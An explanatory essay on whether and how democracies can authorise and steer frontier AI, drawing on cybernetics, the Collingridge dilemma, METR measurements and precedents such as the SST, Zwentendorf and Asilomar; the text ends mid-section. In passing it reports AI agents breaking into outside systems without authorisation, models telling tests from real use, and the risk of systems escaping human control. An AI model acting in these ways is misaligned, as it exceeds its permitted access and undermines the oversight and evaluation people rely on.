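# Democratic control of rapidly advancing AI

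## What the problem is and why AI makes it acute

A few companies decide whether to build ever more capable artificial intelligence (AI), and in the United States no public body has to approve the decision first. These companies are called frontier developers because they train the most capable general-purpose models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their leaders signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary, and so are most of its measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. In early December several bills were circulating in Congress, with no agreement on which of their ideas could become law. Other countries have not gone much further. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare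 and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, found that most efforts to manage AI's risks remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal duties. The best-known case is the European Union's AI Act.

Democratic control of AI would mean that the public, acting through people and bodies that answer to it, decides whether anyone develops advanced AI, how fast and on what terms. This control includes two powers, authorisation and steering. Authorisation is a publicly accountable decision that developers may build a technology or put it to use. Steering means changing a technology's direction, speed or terms once it is under way. No electorate ever voted on whether there should be cars, yet governments have steered the technology for over a century with speed limits, driving tests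 and seat-belt laws. A country can therefore steer a technology tolerably well without having authorised it, or authorise one and then lose control of what follows. The United States has made no such decision to authorise frontier AI, and so far it steers the technology mainly through requests to developers.

In writing about AI, "control" usually means the technical problem of making a model do what its developer wants, rather than democratic control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) distinguish losing control of AI systems from losing control of the things people care about, such as a reliable food supply, and observe that writers often assume the first leads to the second without showing how. The difference matters greatly for a democracy, because a model that obeys its developer perfectly gives the developer a better tool without giving the public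 any say. But the technical problem still matters, because a law that applies to developers works only as far as they can control their own models, and in 2026 AI agents broke into outside systems without authorisation.

### Control as a loop

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. They exclude goals that would be met anyway, such as the sun rising, and goals that could be met only by luck. The definition suits politics because it doesn't require anyone to operate a machine, so it can apply to a government or a schoolteacher.

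Chin and colleagues use cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation that Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s, to explain how to achieve a goal reliably when the surroundings keep changing. In cybernetics, control is a loop. A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and reads the temperature again. A democracy that wants to control AI also has to set a goal, observe, decide, act, and observe again, but AI is much harder to control than room temperature.

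To set a goal, a democracy needs a procedure by which people who disagree can settle on an aim and later change it. Public opinion alone does not provide one. In an AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 64% of Americans thought that AI had been developing "too fast", but they might want a halt, a licence, an audit or fewer chatbots at work, and it takes an institution to turn their opinion into a specific policy. To observe AI, a democracy needs somebody who answers to the public and has enough access to know what the models can do, including the ones that developers have not released.

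Deciding requires a body with the authority to choose, enough expertise to understand the evidence, and the speed to finish before the evidence is out of date. Acting requires enough power to have an effect. Chin and colleagues use "requisite variety", a term from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, for the capacity to counter whatever disturbances the environment produces. A regulator lacks this capacity if its only instrument is a fine too small to change a developer's behavior. When the loop returns to observing, the democracy must be willing to find out that a measure failed and to replace it. At every stage it acts through companies and agencies with their own aims, and if those aims diverge from the public's, each step can appear to work while the democracy gets further from its goal.

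Frontier developers already run loops like this privately. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic will count the threshold as met when its models improve at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. By then, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe it had met the threshold. In early November, it said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates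 AI systems, thinks it already had. The policy has a goal, observation, decision and action, and may well be conscientious. But Anthropic set the threshold, judges whether it has been met, and can change it.

Some social theorists doubt that anyone controls a political system. Watson and Brezovec (2025) describe control as a fantasy on its way out, because societies follow their own internal logic and an outsider can disturb them but never command them. They recommend instead watching how a system behaves and shaping the conditions under which it works. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what the loop consists of. That seems right, and it keeps the standard modest. A democracy needs to get the outcomes it chose more often than chance would produce them, but it need not dictate a laboratory's day-to-day decisions.

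### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why societies so often fail to control new technologies, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but its effects are hard to foresee, so nobody knows what to change. Later the effects are plain, but by then the technology has become entrenched and changing it is slow and expensive.

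The car is a good example of this problem. In 1900 an American city could easily have decided the car's place in its streets, but it could not have foreseen the suburbs, the commuting or the fumes. Half a century later everybody could see these effects, but the car's role was hard to change because homes, shops and jobs stood where only a driver could reach them. The historian Thomas P. Hughes called this process technological momentum. He argued that society can shape a young technology fairly freely, but that the technology increasingly shapes society as investments and habits build up around it.

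AI presents both halves of the dilemma at once: limited knowledge and growing entrenchment. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities grow quickly while evidence about risks comes slowly. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed. Testing has also become less dependable because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Meanwhile, AI is becoming harder to dislodge. Bengio and colleagues report at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems and hundreds of billions of dollars in data-centre investment announced by developers. AP notes that President Trump regards the industry as an engine of the American stock market.

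Collingridge's dilemma is in one respect worse for AI than for the car. In Collingridge's account, people eventually learn a technology's effects because it comes into wide use. But frontier AI developers use new models for their own research before anyone outside has used them, so legislators cannot yet learn about those models from public use. When METR examined Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, the company had three internal models better than any the public had seen.

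People draw opposite lessons from Collingridge's dilemma. Some would require developers to show that a technology is safe before they develop it. Critics answer that nobody can prove a new thing harmless, so the rule would stop good inventions along with bad ones. Others would regulate once harm appears, which relies on the harm being survivable and the technology still being correctable. Those who distrust political control altogether can point out that bad rules also become hard to change. Collingridge himself recommended intelligent trial and error, with decentralised decisions, flexible designs and small steps, so that mistakes do little damage and people learn from them in time. This is only partly possible with AI. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are already on the internet.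 The steps from one model to the next are also not obviously small.

The pacing problem is the related claim that technology changes faster than the law meant to govern it. Larry Downes wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. The Collingridge dilemma is a distinct problem, although Adam Thierer, of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, has called it a restatement of the pacing problem. A parliament able to legislate overnight would have no pacing problem, but it still would not know, early on, what to forbid. And a technology that spreads slowly can become too entrenched to change before anyone has understood it.

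### How fast AI is changing

METR publishes the best-known measure of AI's pace, the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR times human specialists on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to estimate the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. For o3, an OpenAI model of 2025, the horizon was about 110 minutes. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, after METR's update of November 2026, it was about a working week, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who credits the news site The Information. METR (2026) calculated a long-run doubling time of about seven months since 2019; Faisal gives 3.6 months for the latest trend. His figures are second-hand but plausible, since going from 110 minutes to forty hours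 in the roughly year and a half between the two models means doubling about every four months. The measure is narrow. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers mainly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can score, and the human times are those of a newcomer to the project. The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long a model can work unattended. Values above 16 hours were unreliable on METR's earlier set of tasks. The November update added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also concluded that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

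For a legislature, how fast the horizon doubles matters more than its current length. Over the two-year term of a US Congress, a horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(24/*d*), which is about 11 if *d* is seven and about 100 if *d* is 3.6. If the trend held, lawmakers who began drafting a bill when models had a one-hour horizon would finish two years later, when models had a horizon of eleven hours, or a hundred.

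The trend in benchmark time horizons may not hold, and it may already mislead. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these horizons greatly overstate what AI does in real research, where work is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* supports him to a fair degree. In October 2026, by the company's own estimate, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The agents therefore succeeded about half the time on OpenAI tasks of roughly two or three hours, whereas the equivalent length on METR's tasks was a week. METR's own update also supports Naam. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Still, OpenAI's success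 rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled from 23% in March, and seven months is a short time for a bill to move through a legislature.

AI progress may be speeding up, because AI now does part of the work of building AI. If AI systems did this work with little human involvement, the process would be recursive self-improvement. Nobody has shown that this is happening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the strongest evidence of movement towards it. Over 11 weeks, METR reviewed internal test scores, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR also concluded that people still directed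 the work.

That estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, using a similar metric, found only a small increase at its own laboratory. A doubling at one company is therefore a serious possibility but not established, and outsiders cannot settle the question with what the companies have published.

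### Institutions, safety and income

Democratic control of AI depends first on whether institutions can keep up with the technology. Either governments can act faster or somebody can slow AI development down. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that she was more hopeful about federal rules than a year earlier, partly because several states had begun to pass their own laws. The campaign group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development, and its director argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good law. Democrats are due to take over Congress in January 2027, and both ideas have sponsors there, but neither has an agreed bill.

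Speed would matter less if safety research, which makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm or escape human direction, kept pace with capability research, which makes them able to do more. As 80,000 Hours explains, when each model helps to build its successor sooner, there is less time to check that a model is safe before it starts on the next one. OpenAI says that its researchers' documented working weeks on safety and alignment (making a model's aims match people's intentions) rose by 77% between January and September 2026. That figure does not show whether safety work is gaining on capability work, which the same coding agents also speed up. The agents may help capability research more, because training has improved models fastest where a computer can check the answer, and whether a model is safe is often a matter of judgment.

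AI could also shift income from workers to owners of capital. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The trade was hypothetical and the respondents build the product, but a firm that actually made it would be paying for machines instead of people. If many firms did, the labour share (the part of national income paid to people for their work) would probably fall, and owners of capital would receive the difference. This would also affect political power, because people without capital have long had influence over those who govern them through their ability to strike and the government's need for taxes on their wages. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, argue that ordinary incentives could move economies and states away from what people want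 until people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, even if no AI ever seizes power.

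## What democratic authorisation of a technology would require

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alex Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, want democracies to decide whether they want the most advanced AI before anyone builds it. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a computer system that performs every human cognitive function at least as well as the median person. Their argument has five steps:

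1. AGI could do more than any earlier innovation to disrupt economies, politics, culture and communities, so it would profoundly change everyone's life.
2. In a democracy the people are sovereign and govern together as equals, at least through representatives. A choice this large therefore belongs to them.
3. AGI is not inevitable. Somebody is choosing to build it, and at present that means a few people at even fewer companies.
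4. A company's board cannot represent the societies that AGI would change, even where the company has an unusual structure meant to serve the public.
5. A democracy must therefore decide whether it wants AGI at all. Safety rules are necessary, but they only settle how to build it.

The first step is a forecast, and in early 2024 Lazar and Pascal conceded that existing systems were far from AGI. But frontier developers are badly placed to dispute the forecast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that AI is a general substitute for human labour rather than for particular jobs, as Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry, points out. For the third step, Lazar and Pascal offer human cloning as evidence that societies can refuse a technology, but it is weak evidence about AI because human cloning never had hundreds of millions of users.

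The last step, that the people must make the choice explicitly and in advance, is the hardest to defend. It does not follow from the choice belonging to them, since a legislature that could forbid AGI and does not has arguably chosen to allow it. Lazar and Pascal answer that this is choosing "passively, by default". They have a point, because nobody has to give reasons for a default, and voters cannot tell whom to blame if it goes wrong.

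### Inputs and control

Frontier developers consult the public. Anthropic, for instance, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model. Lazar and Pascal welcome such "democratic inputs" but distinguish them from democratic control. Under democratic control, the public or its representatives choose the question, and the company has to abide by the answer. A company that invites input chooses the question itself, decides what to do with the answers, and is unlikely to ask whether it should stop.

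The distinction matters most where the public interest conflicts with investors' returns, for example over which data to train on. Lazar and Pascal expect investors with tens of billions of dollars at stake to win such conflicts, whatever the company's structure. They cite OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. They would therefore want a publicly funded developer alongside the private ones even if the public had voted for AGI.

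### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, issued a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Most people would call the proposal a ban, since developers would have to stop until both conditions were met. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, says it is not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

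Neither condition comes with a threshold or a body to apply it. For scientific consensus, a government could survey researchers and require a fixed majority, or appoint a panel to assess the evidence, as governments do for climate change. Either method would need a rule about which scientists to include, because many of the best-informed ones work for the developers. An AI panel would also have to predict the behaviour of a system that nobody had built, whereas climate scientists can measure the planet they assess. The word "safely" would have to be defined as a level of acceptable risk, since scientists might agree that a project carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe and still disagree about whether that was safe.

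In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because the 95% includes everyone who gave any other answer or none. The poll is decent evidence that public buy-in was missing in 2025, but a poll would be a poor way to establish that the public had bought in, because opinions change when people have to weigh the drawbacks. In Taiwan in 2024, 447 citizens chosen by lottery deliberated on how platforms should deal with deepfake scams, and their support for compulsory algorithmic transparency fell by 27.5 percentage points.

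A referendum or a vote in the legislature would be a better measure, because it produces a decision that somebody has to carry out. It would still need a specified majority and a clear question. Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist for Daily Maverick who wants to put AI to the vote, admits that he has no idea what the ballot paper would ask. The question is hard to write because AI gets more capable by degrees, with no clear point at which a model becomes AGI. A law would therefore have to name a trigger, such as a quantity of computing power or a measured ability to do AI research.

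### Freedom to invent and consent by use

Free societies normally let people build, without asking permission, anything the law does not forbid. On the philosopher Robert Nozick's libertarian view, the state exists mainly to protect people's property. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, replies that AI developers cannot claim absolute ownership of their systems, because many people contributed to the technology, some of it came from public subsidy, and some of the training data was unjustly acquired. But this argument would apply to nearly all modern products, which also owe something to public research. A better reply is that freedom to invent has never included freedom to put other people in serious danger without their agreement. That reply justifies a permission rule only for dangerous AI, so most AI would not need permission.

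A liberal may still worry about majority rule. Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* describes a kind of appeal to democracy that treats the majority's values as the true ones and then pressures minorities to go along. A public vote on which opinions a chatbot may express would justify that worry, but a vote on whether companies may train a system that could escape human control is different, because a minority can't take that risk without imposing it on everyone else.

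Delay also harms people, such as patients who would have benefited from an earlier cure. The institute behind the Statement tries to limit this harm by supporting controllable AI tools for specific problems in health and energy. How much harm this would prevent depends on whether such tools can do what more general systems would have done, which nobody knows.

Using AI does not amount to consenting to its development. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* reports that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, that Meta AI had about as many, and that Google's Gemini had more than 900 million. This is good evidence that people find the products useful. But someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not agreed to the next model, which the developer may already be using internally, and has certainly not agreed on behalf of people who never use AI. In 1748,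 David Hume rejected a similar argument, that anyone who stays in a country consents to its government. He wrote that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship while asleep consents to the captain's rule because he does not jump into the sea. An office worker whose employer and competitors have all adopted AI is in much the same position.

### Dahl on guardianship

Most voters know little about AI, so letting them decide its future may seem reckless. The political scientist Robert Dahl considered the same objection in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from the book, Dahl (1985) calls the alternative to democracy guardianship. This is rule by an elite that has both the knowledge to see what the public good requires and the virtue to pursue it. Plato and Confucius both defended versions of it, and Dahl also finds it in Lenin's idea of a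 vanguard party. He concedes that nuclear weapons are probably the strongest case for guardianship, because few matters are so complex and none could harm so many people.

Dahl then looks at what the nuclear experts had to decide: whether a nuclear war can ever be justified, whether a country may threaten one to prevent it, when, if ever, it should use the weapons and on which targets, and when it would be better to surrender. Each answer depends partly on facts and partly on moral judgement. Even the narrower question of whether a risk is acceptable depends on how good or bad the possible outcomes are, how probable each is, and whether one would rather pursue the best outcome or avoid the worst. Experts may know more about the probabilities, although in nuclear strategy even they rely heavily on intuition. They have no special competence in the rest, and Dahl suspects that their specialised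 training may blunt their moral sense.

The argument applies quite well to AI. An engineer can estimate better than a voter how likely a model is to escape its developer's control, but has no better claim to decide how much of that risk is worth taking for faster medical research. According to Schaefer's *Dahl, Robert. Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1986), Dahl accepts that citizens must delegate some decisions to better-informed people, but objects to crediting those people with superior moral judgement. His remedy is information that the whole population can understand. Bogiatzis-Gibbons adds that citizens need to hear competing experts, because a single group of experts could capture the body it advises.

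By Dahl's reasoning, the Statement on Superintelligence gives scientists too much power. How much risk to accept is a moral question, but the statement's first condition lets scientists block development even if the public is willing to accept the risk. A better rule would have scientists estimate the danger and the public or its representatives decide whether to accept it.

Dahl shows that experts have no special right to decide, but not that the public would decide well. People who badly misjudge the probabilities will get outcomes they did not want. The nuclear precedent is also discouraging, even though voters could remove the governments that owned the weapons. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, Van Buuren examines several views of what nuclear strategy requires and concludes that some fit democracy better than others, but none fits it well enough.

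### Whether governments can be trusted with the decision

Amodei told CBS in September 2026 that a single government could abuse AI just as easily as a single company. American practice gives some grounds for concern. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. The National Security Agency uses a classified process to designate the models. The administration circulated the detailed rules privately to a handful of companies and does not plan to publish them. Stanger considers the review as opaque as the company decisions it examines, and it is hard to see how a voter could judge whether the government was doing it well.

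Bogiatzis-Gibbons would start with the state. His "weak democratic control" covers only governments' own use of AI. They would have to disclose the systems they use and operate them under laws that voters can influence, supervised by a body independent of the executive. Strong control covers all AI, including whether to allow it at all in a field such as child protection. Any licensing regime would need similar safeguards, since a government could refuse a licence to a company that criticised it. Published criteria and appeal to the courts would reduce that danger but not remove it. The argument for public authorisation is that voters can dismiss a government but not Anthropic's board.

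In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI. He argues that the demand does not meet a genuine need for legitimacy and that participation would duplicate existing institutions. Participation also takes time and money, so the most disadvantaged people would have the least say. He adds that popular decisions have their own moral blind spots, and that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt the demand, such as discrimination by a hiring system. He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

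Much of this does not affect Lazar and Pascal's argument. A single vote in a legislature on whether to allow AGI would use an existing institution and require nothing of most citizens. But if the legislature can already ban AGI whenever it likes, it is fair to ask what is missing. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, answer that a law settles only the questions it addresses. If a parliament required watermarks on AI output, it would not have decided that companies may replace translators with machines.

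They base the public's claim on freedom from domination. People whose lives a developer can change at will, and who have no power over the developer in return, are not its equals even if the results are good. To answer Himmelreich's point about costs, they suggest paying participants and letting them govern AI systems rather than design them. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, go further and classify eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, though they accept that democratisation may have drawbacks. Himmelreich is right that competent agencies are needed, and any permission rule would depend on one to examine the models. Without it, a legislature would have to vote on the basis of developers' promises.

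### Which public should decide

If everyone whose life AGI would change should have a say, then the electorate is the whole world. Americans are about 4% of it, yet most of the main frontier developers are subject to American law. Lazar and Pascal write as if each democracy could decide for itself, but their argument does not obviously apply only within national borders. A narrower principle would give a say only to people legally bound by a decision. That fits existing electorates, but it gives a Kenyan translator no say over an American model that replaces her.

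Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that states will remain the main decision-makers, because they enforce laws and are very unlikely to give foreigners a vote. He also points out that nobody can say precisely whom a technology affects, and that the affected group keeps changing. Because there is no global electorate, the political theorist Landemore proposes consulting the public in three stages. AI companies would first use their own models to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. Participants would then deliberate online to test the resulting draft. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies would feed into a global one, with the United Nations as the natural host.

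Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, because users are not a fair sample of humanity and AI models tend to flatten moral differences between cultures. The finished document would not be legally binding, but she compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has gained influence over decades. People outside the United States could give their views through the plan, which no national vote allows. But developers would run the consultation until public bodies took over, so until then it would be an input in Lazar and Pascal's sense.

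A country can authorise or refuse AI development on its own territory and ban the use of models made abroad, but it cannot stop foreign developers from training them. Giving every country a veto would solve this in principle, but any one government could then block the technology for everyone. National authorisation therefore leaves out most of the people AI affects, although it would include far more of them than a company board does.

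### The exchange between Amodei and *Obsolete*

In November 2026 Amodei said that his essays constantly stressed "the need for AI to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". He was responding to an Axios report that executives at other AI companies were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making to superintelligent AI. He called it absurd to suggest that he believed in surrendering human free will. *Obsolete* questioned whether he meant what he said about democracy, and argued that for a technology as transformative as he expects, any democratic process would start by deciding whether to build it. It asked whether the American public, or any other, would choose a technology designed to replace its labour, and whether any public would allow recursive self-improvement if a referendum or a citizens' assembly put the question.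 Amodei had not answered when the *Obsolete* post appeared.

The two were talking about different powers. Amodei has described a power to steer AI. In February 2026 he suggested that representative governments might have input into the document that sets out the values of Anthropic's models, but he would not do this yet because legislatures are so slow. In September, in the essay in which he proposed slowing AI development, he wrote that society must have a say in how AI "is used". He told CBS that he favoured some kind of joint oversight by democratically elected governments, which would be "the work of years". He did not offer the public a decision on whether to build the technology in any of these remarks. Yet he has also written that what he calls powerful AI could arrive as early as 2027. If it does, and joint oversight takes years, the oversight will come too late to authorise building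 it.

*Obsolete* also claims too much. Nobody knows whether every public would vote no, and the questions lead people towards that answer. People asked about a technology that might cure their diseases could well vote yes. But the demand for a vote does not depend on how it would turn out, and on this point *Obsolete* has the stronger argument.

### From toleration to revocable permission

Authorisation comes in degrees. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a scale of six levels, inspired by the levels of automation for self-driving cars. At level 0 a company or government decides alone. At level 1 a democratic process, such as a citizens' assembly, advises it. At level 2 the process produces a full decision, which takes effect unless the company or government vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance. At level 3 the decision is binding. At level 4 a binding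 process starts automatically when a set condition occurs, so nobody has to be willing to call it. At level 5 democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes.

Those levels measure how much power a decision-maker has handed over, whatever the subject. A company could reach level 4 on the rules for its chatbot's tone and still decide alone whether to build its next model. The scale below covers only whether and on what terms developers may go ahead with frontier AI.

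| Degree of authorisation | What the public or its representatives do | Practice in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit toleration | Nothing: developers go ahead because no law forbids it | The basic position in the United States |
| Consultation | Give opinions that developers may ignore | Companies' experiments with public input |
| Review without a veto | Examine a model but cannot stop it | The voluntary American early-access scheme |
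| Conditions in law | Impose duties or ban certain uses, while development continues | The EU's AI Act |
| Explicit permission | Must agree before development or release | Not required in the United States or the EU |
| Explicit, revocable permission | Must agree, and can later withdraw agreement | Not required in the United States or the EU |

Tacit toleration applies to decisions to withhold a model as well as decisions to release one. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its most capable model from the public and offered it to about 50 vetted partners. Stanger thinks this may well have been responsible, but one company made the decision alone and could have chosen to release the model. China comes closer to a permission system, since its internet regulator reviews models before they reach the public. However, that regulator does not answer to an electorate, so its approval is not democratic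 authorisation.

Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding public process can lock in a bad decision if the participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative, which is a good reason to make permission revocable. Stanger gives a small example of how that could work, in which a county historical society would run a local AI system under a three-year charter, with a cap on the system's computing power. The system would shut down unless the society's board voted to renew the charter. A licence for frontier AI could expire in the same way, so that the people who wanted to continue would have to win a vote.

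An expiry date works only if the public body can still enforce a refusal when the date arrives. It could not do so once a model's weights were on the internet. Lazar and Pascal fear a slower loss of control, even if AGI follows instructions. If AGI governs better than people do, officials will be tempted to let it make rules, then enforce them, and eventually choose the priorities. Experience with automation suggests that people who only supervise a machine often fail to use the controls they have. A legislature that relied on AGI to run its hospitals and its economy could keep the legal right to withdraw permission long after losing the ability to do so.

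## How societies have approved, limited or refused earlier technologies

Democracies have refused some technologies and allowed others with conditions, through ordinary means such as budget votes, referendums and licences. How well each one worked depended largely on who was paying for the technology, how easily outsiders could see it, and how many people already relied on it.

### Withdrawing money: the American supersonic airliner

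In 1963 President Kennedy asked Congress to support a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that would fly faster than sound and compete with the Anglo-French Concorde. The government would pay 75% of the development cost, and Boeing later won the contract. Officials already knew about two of the main drawbacks, engine noise and sonic booms. *Advice and Dissent* describes government studies of both between 1960 and 1963, and public hearings on them in Congress. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration set off 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City to test whether residents would put up with them, and ended the tests early after complaints of damage. So lack of foresight, the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, was not the main obstacle. Congress turned against the aircraft only after costs had risen and environmental campaigners had also raised fears about the ozone layer and the climate.

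The Senate rejected new money for the supersonic transport (SST) on 3 December 1970, according to HistoryLink, an online history of Washington State. The two chambers then compromised on funding it until the following March. On 18 March 1971 the House reversed its position of a year earlier and voted 218 to 204 against further funding, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back*. President Nixon telephoned wavering senators to lobby them. Time's *How the SST Died* gives the supporters' last count as 49 senators against and 47 for, with two undecided. On 24 March the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the funds, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23* (1971). The government had by then spent $864 million on the project, according to The University Daily Kansan's *SST Funds Severed; Nixon Denounces Move* (1971).

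Congress nearly reversed the decision. Voteview's roll calls show that the House voted 201 to 195 on 12 May to revive the aircraft, the Senate voted 58 to 37 on 19 May to remove the money, and the House voted 307 to 99 on 29 July to pay for closing the programme down. Airlines had ordered 122 of the aircraft, and 7,500 people lost their jobs.

Withdrawing public money stops a technology when nobody else wants to pay for it, as happened with the American supersonic transport (SST). Congress "declined to continue helping fund this development", as Nixon put it in his *Statement About Senate Action Disapproving Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program* (1971), but it never banned the aircraft. Boeing could have carried on with its own money and did not, which suggests that the SST was a poor investment. Concorde went into service in 1976, but only the British and French national airlines ever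 bought it.

### A referendum: Zwentendorf

Austria's parliament voted unanimously to order a nuclear power plant, and construction began at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, in April 1972. Four years later the government started a campaign to educate the public about nuclear power. The campaign provoked public argument, with large demonstrations in 1977, and Chancellor Bruno Kreisky put the matter to a referendum. On 5 November 1978, 50.47% of voters voted no. The margin was 30,068 out of nearly 3.2 million valid votes, on a turnout of 64%. Within six weeks parliament banned the use of nuclear fission for Austria's energy supply. The completed plant, which had cost about 5.2 billion schillings, never ran.

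The vote is hard to interpret because Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave some conservatives who supported nuclear power a reason to vote against it. He stayed in office and won a larger majority in 1979. But parliament kept the ban, and attempts to reverse it faded after the Chernobyl accident of 1986.

Austria's rejection of the Zwentendorf nuclear plant is an unusually clear case of a late refusal. Changing course at that stage was expensive, as Collingridge expected, but no household or factory yet depended on the plant's electricity. The money had already been spent, whichever way people voted. The question was also simple, since a reactor is either on or off. However, Austrians had no vote on other countries' reactors, and fallout from Chernobyl still reached them.

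### A moratorium by scientists: recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. People in the field were the first to worry about it. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had joined DNA from a monkey virus to bacterial genes, and a colleague feared that tumour genes from the virus might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg held off further experiments because he could not be certain that his own staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

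By mid-1973 other scientists had put a working resistance gene into *E. coli*. On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking all researchers to defer two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, these were giving bacteria a resistance they did not already have and linking animal-virus genes to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. Although the letter had no legal force, every laboratory complied.

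The pause led to a conference at Asilomar, California, on 24–27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists had little data, and some objected to the outcome, but they agreed that research should resume with precautions matched to the hazard. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work, turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, with airlocks and showers on exit. Biological containment relied on weakened bacteria. At the EK2 level, on average only one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants.

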